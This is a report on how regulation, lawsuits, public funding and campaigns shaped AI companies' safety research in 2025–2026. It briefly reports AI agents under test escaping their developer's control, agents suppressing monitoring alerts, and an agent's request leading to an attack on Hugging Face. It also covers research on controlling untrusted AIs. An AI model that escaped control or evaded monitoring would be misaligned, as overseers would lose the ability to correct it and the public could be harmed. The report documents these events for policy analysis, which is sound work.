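Until August 2026, the European Commission depended on AI companies to grant access to their models voluntarily. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that, as of May 2026, OpenAI had offered access to a cybersecurity model, but Anthropic had not offered access to Mythos after four or five meetings about it.

Since 2 August the Commission has been able to demand documents, access models to evaluate them itself and order corrective measures. Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is the higher one for companies with turnover above €500 million, which include the largest developers. In extreme cases the Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

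The European Commission sent its first requests for information in late August. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests, one about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release, and another about copyright. It gives the figure of 30 only for the copyright requests, so it is unclear how many companies had to answer questions about safety. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

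Nemko Digital reports that the Commission asked what access companies give to outside evaluators and what they do with the evaluators' safety recommendations. The question about recommendations addresses research that a company has but doesn't act on. In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies, and Arab 48's *European AI Law Enters the Test of Practical Enforcement* (2026) says that a request does not mean a company has broken the law.

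All this gives a regulator information that companies already have. The next step, in which the Commission tests a model itself, would produce new evidence, and the Commission is building secure environments for such tests. But it may not have enough staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

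### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, and a summary of their assessments when they release a new model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were already publishing both kinds of document, but a company that ignores its own framework now breaks the law and faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

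The law also requires the companies to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, by default every three months. They did not do this before. These summaries could have covered a system like OpenAI's research model, but a company has to summarise only the assessments it has made. Companies must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody's life is in imminent danger.

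The definition of catastrophic risk is much narrower than the EU's list of examples. It requires a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, so any number of separate suicides would not meet it.

SB 53 protects employees who work on these risks if they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a violation of the law. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report internally. This partly addresses the complaint in the "Right to Warn" letter that whistleblower laws cover only illegal conduct. But employees have to take their concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, or somebody in the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. The law doesn't protect conversations with outside safety researchers, so it would not have covered the three OpenAI researchers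 who talked to Greenblatt. It is also unclear whether the law would help an employee who wanted to report that managers had denied a long-term project the chips it needed.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and resembles California's SB 53. It mainly adds a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a new office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. A company that already complies with SB 53 will have to report incidents faster and will have a second supervisor, but it will need to do little extra research.

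Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028, which neither of the other two states requires. An auditor can hold a company only to the tests it promised to run.

Two California bills from 2025 proposed state oversight of AI certifiers and auditors. As introduced, SB 813 would have had the state approve private bodies to certify developers, and would have given certified developers some protection in court. Developers seeking certification would have had to meet a standard they did not write, which could have led to new tests. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report their misconduct. This would have made audits more trustworthy but would not have expanded what they covered.

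### The White House Accord and the federal investigation

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long and voluntary. The companies agreed to four layers of control: internal monitoring of their models, a team that checks the monitoring, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports.

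The monitoring covers whether models hack systems they shouldn't, as well as areas "like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The companies already studied these subjects. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not set a common auditor or a single testing method. The companies will meet to write standards themselves. The four layers contain no duty to publish, so an auditor could find a serious gap in a company's research and report it only to the board.

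The Accord may still matter as a draft of future law. Its signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn its steps into law, and they would find such a law harder to oppose after signing. A new federal task force also has 120 days from early October to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

The Federal Trade Commission's investigation of AI companies, which it confirmed the day after the signing, has more legal force because the agency can compel companies to produce documents, including unpublished studies. But its job is to find unfair or deceptive conduct. If a company made no claims about a risk and never studied it, the agency has little basis for a case unless the product itself was unfair to consumers. The investigation is therefore better suited to exposing withheld research than to getting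 neglected research done.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing, in breach of the state's unfair competition law, and that the testing was a public nuisance (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*). Both claims rest on general laws much older than SB 53.

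The suit has already made one new figure public. IBTimes UK reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI has told Bonta's office about more than 80 occasions when agents it was testing escaped its control. The count is OpenAI's own, nobody has confirmed that each case was an attack, and no court has ruled on any of the allegations. The office had subpoenaed OpenAI in October. On the scale in the first section, this counts as disclosing information the developer already had.

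Bonta complains that the full extent of the violations is unknown because OpenAI has not been open about them, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He asks the court to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Such an order could in principle require better testing. The penalties alone are unlikely to persuade anyone to change. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so if a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000. The total could be much larger if the court counted each person OpenAI misled as a separate violation.

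Bonta also uses OpenAI's own publications against it. He cites its October report that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and its finding, published a month later, that more capable models are harder to supervise. Delaney and Guest had warned that safety research could hurt a developer in court, and Bonta is now using it that way. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has identified, and points to the technical and independent reports it has published since the attack. If publishing such reports brings a company more legal trouble than silence would, its rivals may decide not to publish. SB 53 and the EU code reduce that incentive by making some reports compulsory for everyone.

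### A legal right to data

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a way to get usage records that the companies control. Article 40 gives them a right to data from online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU, about 25 services in all. In April 2026, the Commission said that ChatGPT should count as one of them (CNA, *EU says OpenAI offers to open access to cybersecurity model*). By September it had designated ChatGPT as a search engine, because the law has no category for AI services (Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*).

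The article gives researchers two rights. They can ask a platform directly for data that anyone can see on its site, such as public posts. Since October 2025, they have also been able to apply through a regulator for non-public data, which would include private conversations with a chatbot. Matheson's *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act* sets out the procedure for these applications. A psychologist in Germany, for example, might want such conversations to check OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of its weekly users show signs of suicidal planning.

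1. She applies to the German regulator, or directly to the Irish one, because OpenAI runs its European business from Dublin.
2. If she chose the German regulator, it makes a first assessment and forwards the application to Ireland.
3. The Irish regulator decides whether she qualifies. She must be independent of commercial interests, able to protect the data, and in need of it to study a systemic risk in the EU.
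4. If she qualifies, the regulator sends OpenAI a formal request. OpenAI can challenge it in court or ask for changes.
5. If they disagree about the changes, a mediator may step in.
6. She gets the data. The regulator keeps checking that she meets the conditions and can end her access.

By June 2026 no researcher had reached the fourth step in Ireland, where most of the large platforms are based. The regulator had sent no requests to platforms and had reportedly rejected one application. The procedure was only eight months old, but that is a long time given how fast models change.

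The right to public data has a longer but discouraging record. X, the social network, accepted 4.7% of researchers' requests. In December 2025 the Commission fined it €120 million, including €40 million for failures over researchers' access. Marsh and Seiling (2026) point out in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* that the access X did offer was equivalent to a service anyone could buy for $5,000 a month. X had also rejected applicants who could not prove that the data would serve only research on systemic risks. The Commission called this reading of the law too narrow and treated a wait of more than two months as illegal delay, according to *Digital Services Act*, an article in the German outlet Netzpolitik.

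Researchers can enforce this right themselves. In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit, free access to public data for a study of the Hungarian elections. The ruling lets researchers sue where they are based (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026, *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*). Democracy Reporting International had lost an earlier case over the German elections because it waited too long to go to court.

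If the psychologist requested data on ChatGPT, OpenAI might argue that the product's designation as a search engine covers searches but not conversations about someone's despair. It might also offer her totals instead of transcripts. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, observes that the law never defines "data" and that platforms take it to mean aggregated, anonymised and predefined datasets. A weekly total would only repeat OpenAI's own count. She would have to read conversations to check it, and regulators would rightly be cautious about exposing such private material.

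Even full transcripts would not answer the hardest question, which is how a system affects people. Stravato Emes (2026) argues in *Why Better Platform Data Won't Show Regulators What They Need to See* that platform data shows only what the system did. The psychologist would also have to follow users over time, with their consent, and compare their records with their health. Still, she could then study many more people, for much longer, than the trial by OpenAI and MIT did.

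### Whether legal duties narrow research

A company with a fixed safety budget will spend it first on what the law names. The EU code names four risks, SB 53 covers only catastrophes caused by a single incident, and the Accord mentions weapons and hacking. A manager who has complied with all three has a good excuse to refuse a study of dependence on AI. Residents of New Sarpy had a similar problem when officials dismissed their measurements of short peaks in air pollution because the legal limits were averages.

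Yet companies were already concentrating on cyberattacks and weapons before these rules applied, as Chalkidis and Søgaard's search of developers' reports from 2022 to 2025 showed. SB 53 was not in force in any of those years, and the EU's duties began only in August 2025. Legislators seem to have put into law priorities that the companies already had. The rules are therefore a poor explanation for the gaps, though they could help the gaps persist. It is too early to tell whether they will, since the Commission has had enforcement powers for only a few months.

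Without legal duties, the companies would choose all the questions themselves, and their record over the past few years shows roughly which ones. Amending a duty that names the wrong risks is also easier than creating a new one. If the EU code named emotional dependence alongside manipulation, every signatory would have to assess it before releasing a model and, unless an exemption applied, find outside evaluators who understood it. Four weeks of testing before release would be too short to study emotional dependence, so regulators would have to require longer studies after release. Researchers would also need the user records that Article 40 provides for, which they had not received through the Irish regulator by June 2026.

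## Publicly and philanthropically funded research

Governments and foundations can fund neglected research themselves, without passing a law or waiting for a company's invitation. How much this achieves depends on what a study needs besides money. A psychologist studying how well chatbots persuade people needs only ordinary accounts and a few thousand paid volunteers, but a computer scientist studying how deception develops during training needs far more computing power, or a company's permission to examine its models.

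Less than a decade ago, researchers could train a language model on a handful of chips. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 chips and hundreds of millions of dollars of computing. Few grants would cover that. Academics can instead train small models or modify open ones, but a small model may not behave like a large one. Companies don't sell access to their unreleased models, so outsiders have to negotiate it with each company. Even taking a job at one may not provide that access, since some company employees told Transformer that they had little more than academics did.

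### Outside funding beside company spending

Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of very powerful AI, according to Transformer, which the foundation also funds. The British government runs two programmes, the Alignment Project and Safeguarded AI, aimed at gaps that Delaney and Guest identified. The table compares these programmes with the one large safety budget Anthropic has announced, which is for its work with Accenture.

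| Source of money | Reported amount | Period | Estimated yearly amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | More than $205 million | From January 2024 | $100 million |
| Alignment Project | More than £27 million | First round of grants | $36 million, in 2026 only |
| Safeguarded AI | £59 million | Mid-2024 to the end of 2027 | $23 million |
| Anthropic, for embedded evaluation | At least $1 billion | Five years | $200 million |

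The last column is a rough estimate that assumes Coefficient Giving's total covers about two years and each budget is spread evenly. On those assumptions, the three outside sources together provide about $160 million a year, less than Anthropic expects to spend on one kind of safety work. The comparison leaves out other foundations and governments, and Anthropic's figure is planned spending. Some of the outside money pays for training new researchers rather than for research.

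None of this shows what the companies spend on safety research as a whole. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, claims in *We have no science of safe AI* that safety gets only a fraction of the resources that go into making models more capable. That is plausible, but "a fraction" could mean a third or a thousandth. Either way, outside funders can't match the companies on every topic, so the topics these funders choose matter a great deal.

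### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project, a research fund, in July 2025 with over £15 million, according to its *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025). By February 2026 the fund had more than £27 million and had chosen its first 60 projects, in eight countries. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million and average roughly £450,000.

The fund asks researchers to work on either of two questions set out in the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*: how to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things even if they try to, and how to design systems that don't try. The first closely matches "controlling untrusted AIs", a category in which Delaney and Guest found no company papers. The second is broad enough to cover the companies' favourite topics as well as neglected ones.

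Grantees can also get advice from the institute's researchers and computing power. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported that the fund had up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. That would be about £83,000 per project if divided equally among 60, which is useful for experiments on existing models but far too little to train a frontier model. The fund also offers credits for using companies' models through an API.

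OpenAI's grant makes up about a fifth of the total funding, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud computing business also contributed. Sydney Levine, a Google DeepMind scientist, sits on the advisory board alongside academics and the head of Redwood Research. In the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, Mia Glaese of OpenAI said the field needed "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches". But during METR's investigation, Glaese wanted to limit what outsiders examined.

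The first grants date from February 2026. Researchers had less than a year to produce results by the end of 2026, so it is too early to judge the fund by their findings. Its future is also uncertain. The government promised a second round for the summer, but by August the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* said that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though the institute still expected to offer other academic grants.

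### Safeguarded AI

Delaney and Guest had predicted that companies would continue to neglect safety by design. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds risky long-term research, began its £59 million programme on safety by design in 2024. It wanted to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would check the actions of other AI agents. ARIA hoped for numerical safety guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aircraft.

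Suppose, for example, that an AI system controls part of an electricity grid. Engineers could test it in thousands of simulations and still miss a rare failure. With formal verification, they write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification, such as a limit on the probability of a blackout. An AI system then searches for a certificate, a mathematical object that proves the controller meets the specification. Finding a certificate may be very hard, but a small, trusted program can check one with little computation, so nobody has to trust the AI system that found it.

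The proof covers only what the engineers wrote down. If their model of the grid leaves out ice storms, the certificate doesn't cover them. People therefore have to examine the model and the specification very carefully, and part of the programme funds tools to help them.

In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA cancelled a competition that would have given a non-profit £18 million to develop the necessary machine learning. The programme's director, David Dalrymple, now expected frontier models to gain most of these abilities anyway. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he says that the agency would probably have found no applicant worth funding. ARIA moved the money to open-source tools for writing and checking proofs.

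It later also cancelled a planned round of projects on physical systems and turned mainly to cybersecurity. Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple, explains in *Safeguarded AI* that governments had become less likely to agree in time on a gatekeeper for powerful AI. She hopes instead to make society more resilient. One candidate project is a firewall, with a proof that it works, to protect power grids and water systems from increasingly capable attackers.

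This is a sensible use of public money, but it moves away from the gap that Delaney and Guest described. Verified software can limit the damage that a dangerous AI system does, but it can't show that the system itself is safe. For example, proving that a firewall works doesn't reveal the intentions of the model that wrote it. Ammann acknowledges that the programme's success still depends on how reliable and well aligned frontier models are.

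The early results are modest. One team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The tools were still in development in May 2026, and the programme runs until the end of 2027. An older American military programme gives some reason for optimism, because its verified software withstood hired attackers, even on a helicopter with a crew. But the work needed for such proofs has grown very quickly with the size of the system, and ARIA is betting that AI can change this.

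### AI persuasion against human experts

Strauss and colleagues also found few company papers on persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on it, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes and rated it again. The researchers randomly assigned participants to an AI model or a human persuader without telling them which. A control group chatted with an AI model about a nonpolitical topic.

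The human persuaders had strong incentives. They included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the proposals, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and the AI models moved it by 4.6 points more. The models beat professional fundraisers by 5.9 points and members of the public by 8.2.

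The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. The debaters improved by only one point, which could easily have been due to chance. Limiting the AI worked much better. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

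The likely explanation is the number of factual claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slower version made about 12. Inaccurate claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart. This suggests that limiting the length and speed of replies might reduce the risk more than a warning label would.

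In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, people who had talked to the AI gave 21 pence more, and people who had talked to professional fundraisers gave 7 pence more.

Most of the effect wore off. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared. A single conversation therefore seems to matter little in the long run, but people talk to chatbots repeatedly, and the study can't show whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

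UK AISI supported the study and employed five of its eight authors. The researchers tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and seem to have needed no special access. They withheld most of the transcripts, partly because conversations labelled with their persuasive effect could help someone train a more manipulative model, so publicly funded researchers can have good reasons for secrecy too.

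### A trial with laboratory novices

Developers have long studied, mostly with written tests, whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. By early 2025 models were outscoring experts on many of these tests, but nobody knew how much the models would help a beginner in a laboratory.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far of whether AI helps novices do laboratory biology. The researchers gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks representing skills needed to make a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The scientists who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

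Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks and tended to get further before failing.

The trial is good evidence against a very large effect but can't rule out a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial lost most of its statistical power. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The best estimate from pooling all the tasks was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6 times.

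The study was not entirely independent of the three developers. Its funders were two philanthropies, Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all three developers belong. Staff from the developers also helped with the design. The researchers used models without the safety filters that block dangerous biological questions, which probably required the companies' cooperation. However, the funders had no authority over the design or how the researchers carried it out, and the researchers registered the main comparison in advance, so a funder would have had few ways to secure a reassuring result.

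### Findings about old models

Four new frontier models came out during the trial, which ended in August 2025. Participants did not get GPT-5 until the seventh week, or Claude Opus 4.1 until the last. By the time the paper came out in February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had released newer models, so the paper describes what beginners could do with models that many users had already replaced.

Delay matters more for some findings than for others. If AI can already out-argue champion debaters, newer models probably can too, but a finding that it gave beginners little help in mid-2025 is much weaker evidence about the following year. A company that cited the trial as proof of safety in late 2026 would be misusing it. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that improvements in AI coding had already made specialised biological software easier to use than in mid-2025. Zhang, Knight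 and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that AI substantially helped novices, though on computer tasks rather than in a laboratory.

One of the trial's organisers, writing for METR (2026), proposes running such trials about every six months and testing several models together. The first trial cost $1.9 million, but most of that was fixed, so adding a model would cost little. Later trials could also use the first one's data on how beginners do without AI. Repeated trials would still come too late for a model that its developer can't withdraw, such as one whose files anyone can download.

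### Who pays and who leaves

Public funding may relieve companies of costs they should bear. A drug company pays for trials of its own drug, and by the same logic an AI developer should pay to find out whether its own chatbot harms people. The argument is weaker for general knowledge, such as better methods of proof, because every developer can use it and so each has a reason to let someone else pay.

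A public funder can avoid some of this subsidy by withdrawing when it expects companies to do the work anyway. ARIA, which funds work that is unlikely to happen otherwise, cancelled an £18 million competition for this reason. Companies can also contribute to a common fund, as they did for the Alignment Project and the novice trial. But these contributions are voluntary, and a company could stop paying if the results became inconvenient. A compulsory levy would require companies to keep paying whatever the results.

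Companies also hire away the researchers. Transformer estimates that a doctoral student in computer science earns about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff, and by 2020 most new PhDs in AI-related fields were already going into industry. Losing even one person can be serious for a small group. The novice trial took a team of four more than a year, and its organiser considers a lack of talent, especially people who can run a complicated study, a bigger obstacle than a lack of money.

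Some people leave the companies for public and nonprofit organisations. UK AISI has hired over 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and METR has also recruited from the companies. Applications to MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, have risen about twentyfold in three years. There seem to be plenty of beginners, but they can't immediately replace someone who has already run a large trial.

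A third worry is that outside funders think like the companies. Transformer describes a small community in London and the San Francisco Bay Area where funders, non-profit staff and company researchers often share offices, friends and former employers. Its sources thought that people mostly handled the resulting conflicts of interest in good faith; even so, they can still overlook the same questions. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, blames Anthropic's leaders and associated funders for what he considers a misguided enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability. That was already the companies' second-largest topic in 2024, so donors who favour it may be adding to an area that already gets plenty of research.

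Neither British programme targets loneliness, dependence or loss of skill among chatbot users. UK AISI has a separate scheme for risks to society, with 20 grants of up to £200,000 each, according to its *Strengthening AI Resilience*. Those grants total at most £4 million, less than a sixth of the Alignment Project's first round.

### Effects on the companies

All this work can produce new studies and independent evidence, but changes in a company's product or training are much harder to trace to it. Dalrymple hopes that developers will use ARIA's tools to train models to write code with proofs. Developers have a commercial reason to do so, since a proof must hold in every case and is harder to cheat than an ordinary test. A developer could adopt the tools for that reason alone, without using them to make its models safer.

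The novice trial affected forecasts. According to METR, experts had expected AI to help more, and several lowered their estimates of current risk. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasts of biological risk moved closer together after people saw the results and each other's predictions. Some experts also told NTI that efforts to connect language models to biological tools had slowed, possibly because Anthropic and OpenAI had become more cautious. The trial probably didn't cause that caution, since it found little benefit from AI.

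The clearest change came from work inside a company. METR and Redwood Research, both non-profits in a field that depends mostly on donors, examined OpenAI's monitoring system, and OpenAI says it fixed the flaws they found. Donations can fund such researchers, but they also needed OpenAI to give them access.

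## Ratings, protests and open letters

Campaigners usually have no money to offer an AI company and no legal power over it, but they can make it look bad compared with its rivals or its own promises. The company may then lose recruits, customers or the goodwill of politicians who could regulate it. Delaney and Guest listed a reputation for safety among the incentives that shape company research, so outsiders might change the research by changing what earns that reputation.

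Outside critics can't tell a company that withholds a study from one that never ran it, so they can't credit the first or blame the second. It is much easier to criticise a company that promised a safety report and then released the model without one. Companies also won't lose staff or customers to a more careful rival if they all omit the same study.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies twice a year in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the fourth edition, published in July 2026, the institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling future systems that match or surpass people), governance, and information sharing. They used system cards, research papers, benchmark scores, news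 reports and a survey of the companies, and stopped collecting evidence on 3 June.

Seven outside experts then graded the domains they knew about. They included the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Sharon Li, and Sneha Revanur, who runs a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators. They worked from grading sheets and did not test models themselves. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a sheet from the previous edition, notes that UK AISI received an early snapshot of a model on 22 September 2025 and looked for misaligned behaviour such as self-preservation. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify the companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful.

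| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Existential safety | Information sharing | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | D+ | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | D | B- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | F | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | F | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | F | D | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | No |
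| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | D- | No |

Companies can raise their Index score with either research or documents, but documents are easier. The overall score is the average of six domains, and three of them (safety frameworks, governance and information sharing) mostly concern written policies and disclosure. Published research on extreme risks is one of four indicators under existential safety. If the four were weighted equally, this research would make up about 4% of the overall score. How openly a company publishes its whistleblowing policy would count just as much. Another indicator records whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, which is more a political position than a safety practice.

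The graders noted that no company had run a controlled trial of whether its flagship model in the Index helps people do harm, and that almost none had arranged a truly independent review of their safety tests. But no indicator is devoted to multi-agent safety. The institute also concedes that its section on current harms relies on benchmarks and known incidents, and so probably understates harms such as psychosis, self-harm and the loss of independent thinking. A company that ran the first good study of dependence on chatbots would gain little, because the research indicator covers only extreme risks.

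eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use. OpenAI is a good example. The institute ranked it first for risk assessment, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covered the results on 7 July. The next day, one of the agents that OpenAI was testing left the request for help that led to the attack on Hugging Face. The written comments were more useful than the ranking. The graders had criticised companies for paying too little attention to the risks of using models internally, and the institute had advised OpenAI to assess those risks before broad internal use instead of afterwards.

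### What companies changed because of the Index

The clearest effect is on disclosure. The institute announced in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) that five leading companies had taken part in its survey for the first time. Some of their answers were new to the public, such as OpenAI's statement that it had given outside testers early checkpoints of a model. In 2026 Meta and Google DeepMind shared details of their whistleblowing arrangements, some of them through the survey. Answering the survey is one of the indicators, so companies that don't answer lose marks. xAI, which had answered before, still did not answer in 2026.

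The Index is harder to credit with changes in research or policy. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place after it published a more detailed safety framework and ran more tests. But legal deadlines were approaching in Europe and the United States, so Meta would have had reason to improve its paperwork anyway.

Meanwhile the four highest-ranked companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause if their models became too dangerous, in some cases because competitors might not pause. One grader thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry, yet Anthropic still ranked first. A ranking can show which company is least bad, but that company has little reason to fear being overtaken when its competitors are also weakening their commitments.

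### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025 campaigners tried a narrower approach and held Google to one promise. The company had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Signatories agreed to assess a frontier model's risks before deploying it, to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", and to explain how governments and other outsiders were involved.

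Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. On 3 April its head of product for Gemini, Tulsee Doshi, said that Google had run safety tests but regarded the release as "experimental", according to TIME. The press drew attention to the missing report before the protesters did. On 9 April, Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, described the omission as an apparent breach of Google's promises. Google would not tell them whether UK AISI had tested the model.

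Google published a short model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, that did not mention outside testing. On 28 April it added details of its tests and a reference to unnamed "third-party external testers". PauseAI, a campaign group that wants to halt the development of frontier AI, sets out this timeline in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*.

On 30 June PauseAI held what it called its biggest protest yet, outside Google DeepMind's London office. PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) gives a moratorium as the group's ultimate goal, but the protesters asked for much less. They wanted Google to accept that a model is deployed once the public can use it, to publish a timetable for future safety reports, and to name the outsiders who test each model and say when they tested it.

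A member of parliament also asked the British government whether Google had kept its promises. The minister, Feryal Clark, replied on 7 July that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements, and welcomed a new framework from Google. In her answer, which Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025) reproduces, she did not say whether Google had kept its promises with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reply gave Google little reason to fear losing the government's goodwill.

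PauseAI's volunteers then emailed their representatives. On 29 August, 60 UK parliamentarians, including members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, made the same three demands in an open letter to Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63 names, among them a former defence secretary and two bishops.

*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Google's reply that it was keeping its commitments and that UK AISI and other outsiders had tested the model. Google told TIME that the other testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. The campaigners had complained that Google would not say whether the government had tested the model. Google also said that it had given UK AISI the model only after releasing it, so the government could not have tested it before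 release. The Seoul promise includes the words "as appropriate", so it is debatable whether Google broke it.

On the scale in the first section, this is disclosure of information the developer already had. The campaign probably deserves much of the credit, because Google had refused to answer the same question in April and answered it when a magazine was about to report the letter. The campaign deserves less credit for the safety reports, because Google had published the first two versions two months before the protest and in May had already promised the longer report that came out in late June.

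### Google's later reports

Google published its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) in November, the month it released the model. The report describes tests that independent groups ran on a slightly earlier version. It names the laboratory that ran a trial with an older Gemini model, but refers to those who tested the new model for chemical, biological and nuclear risks only as "third party evaluator(s)". Mowshowitz complained that he could not see why Google left them anonymous, since named testers could have confirmed the basic facts on release day.

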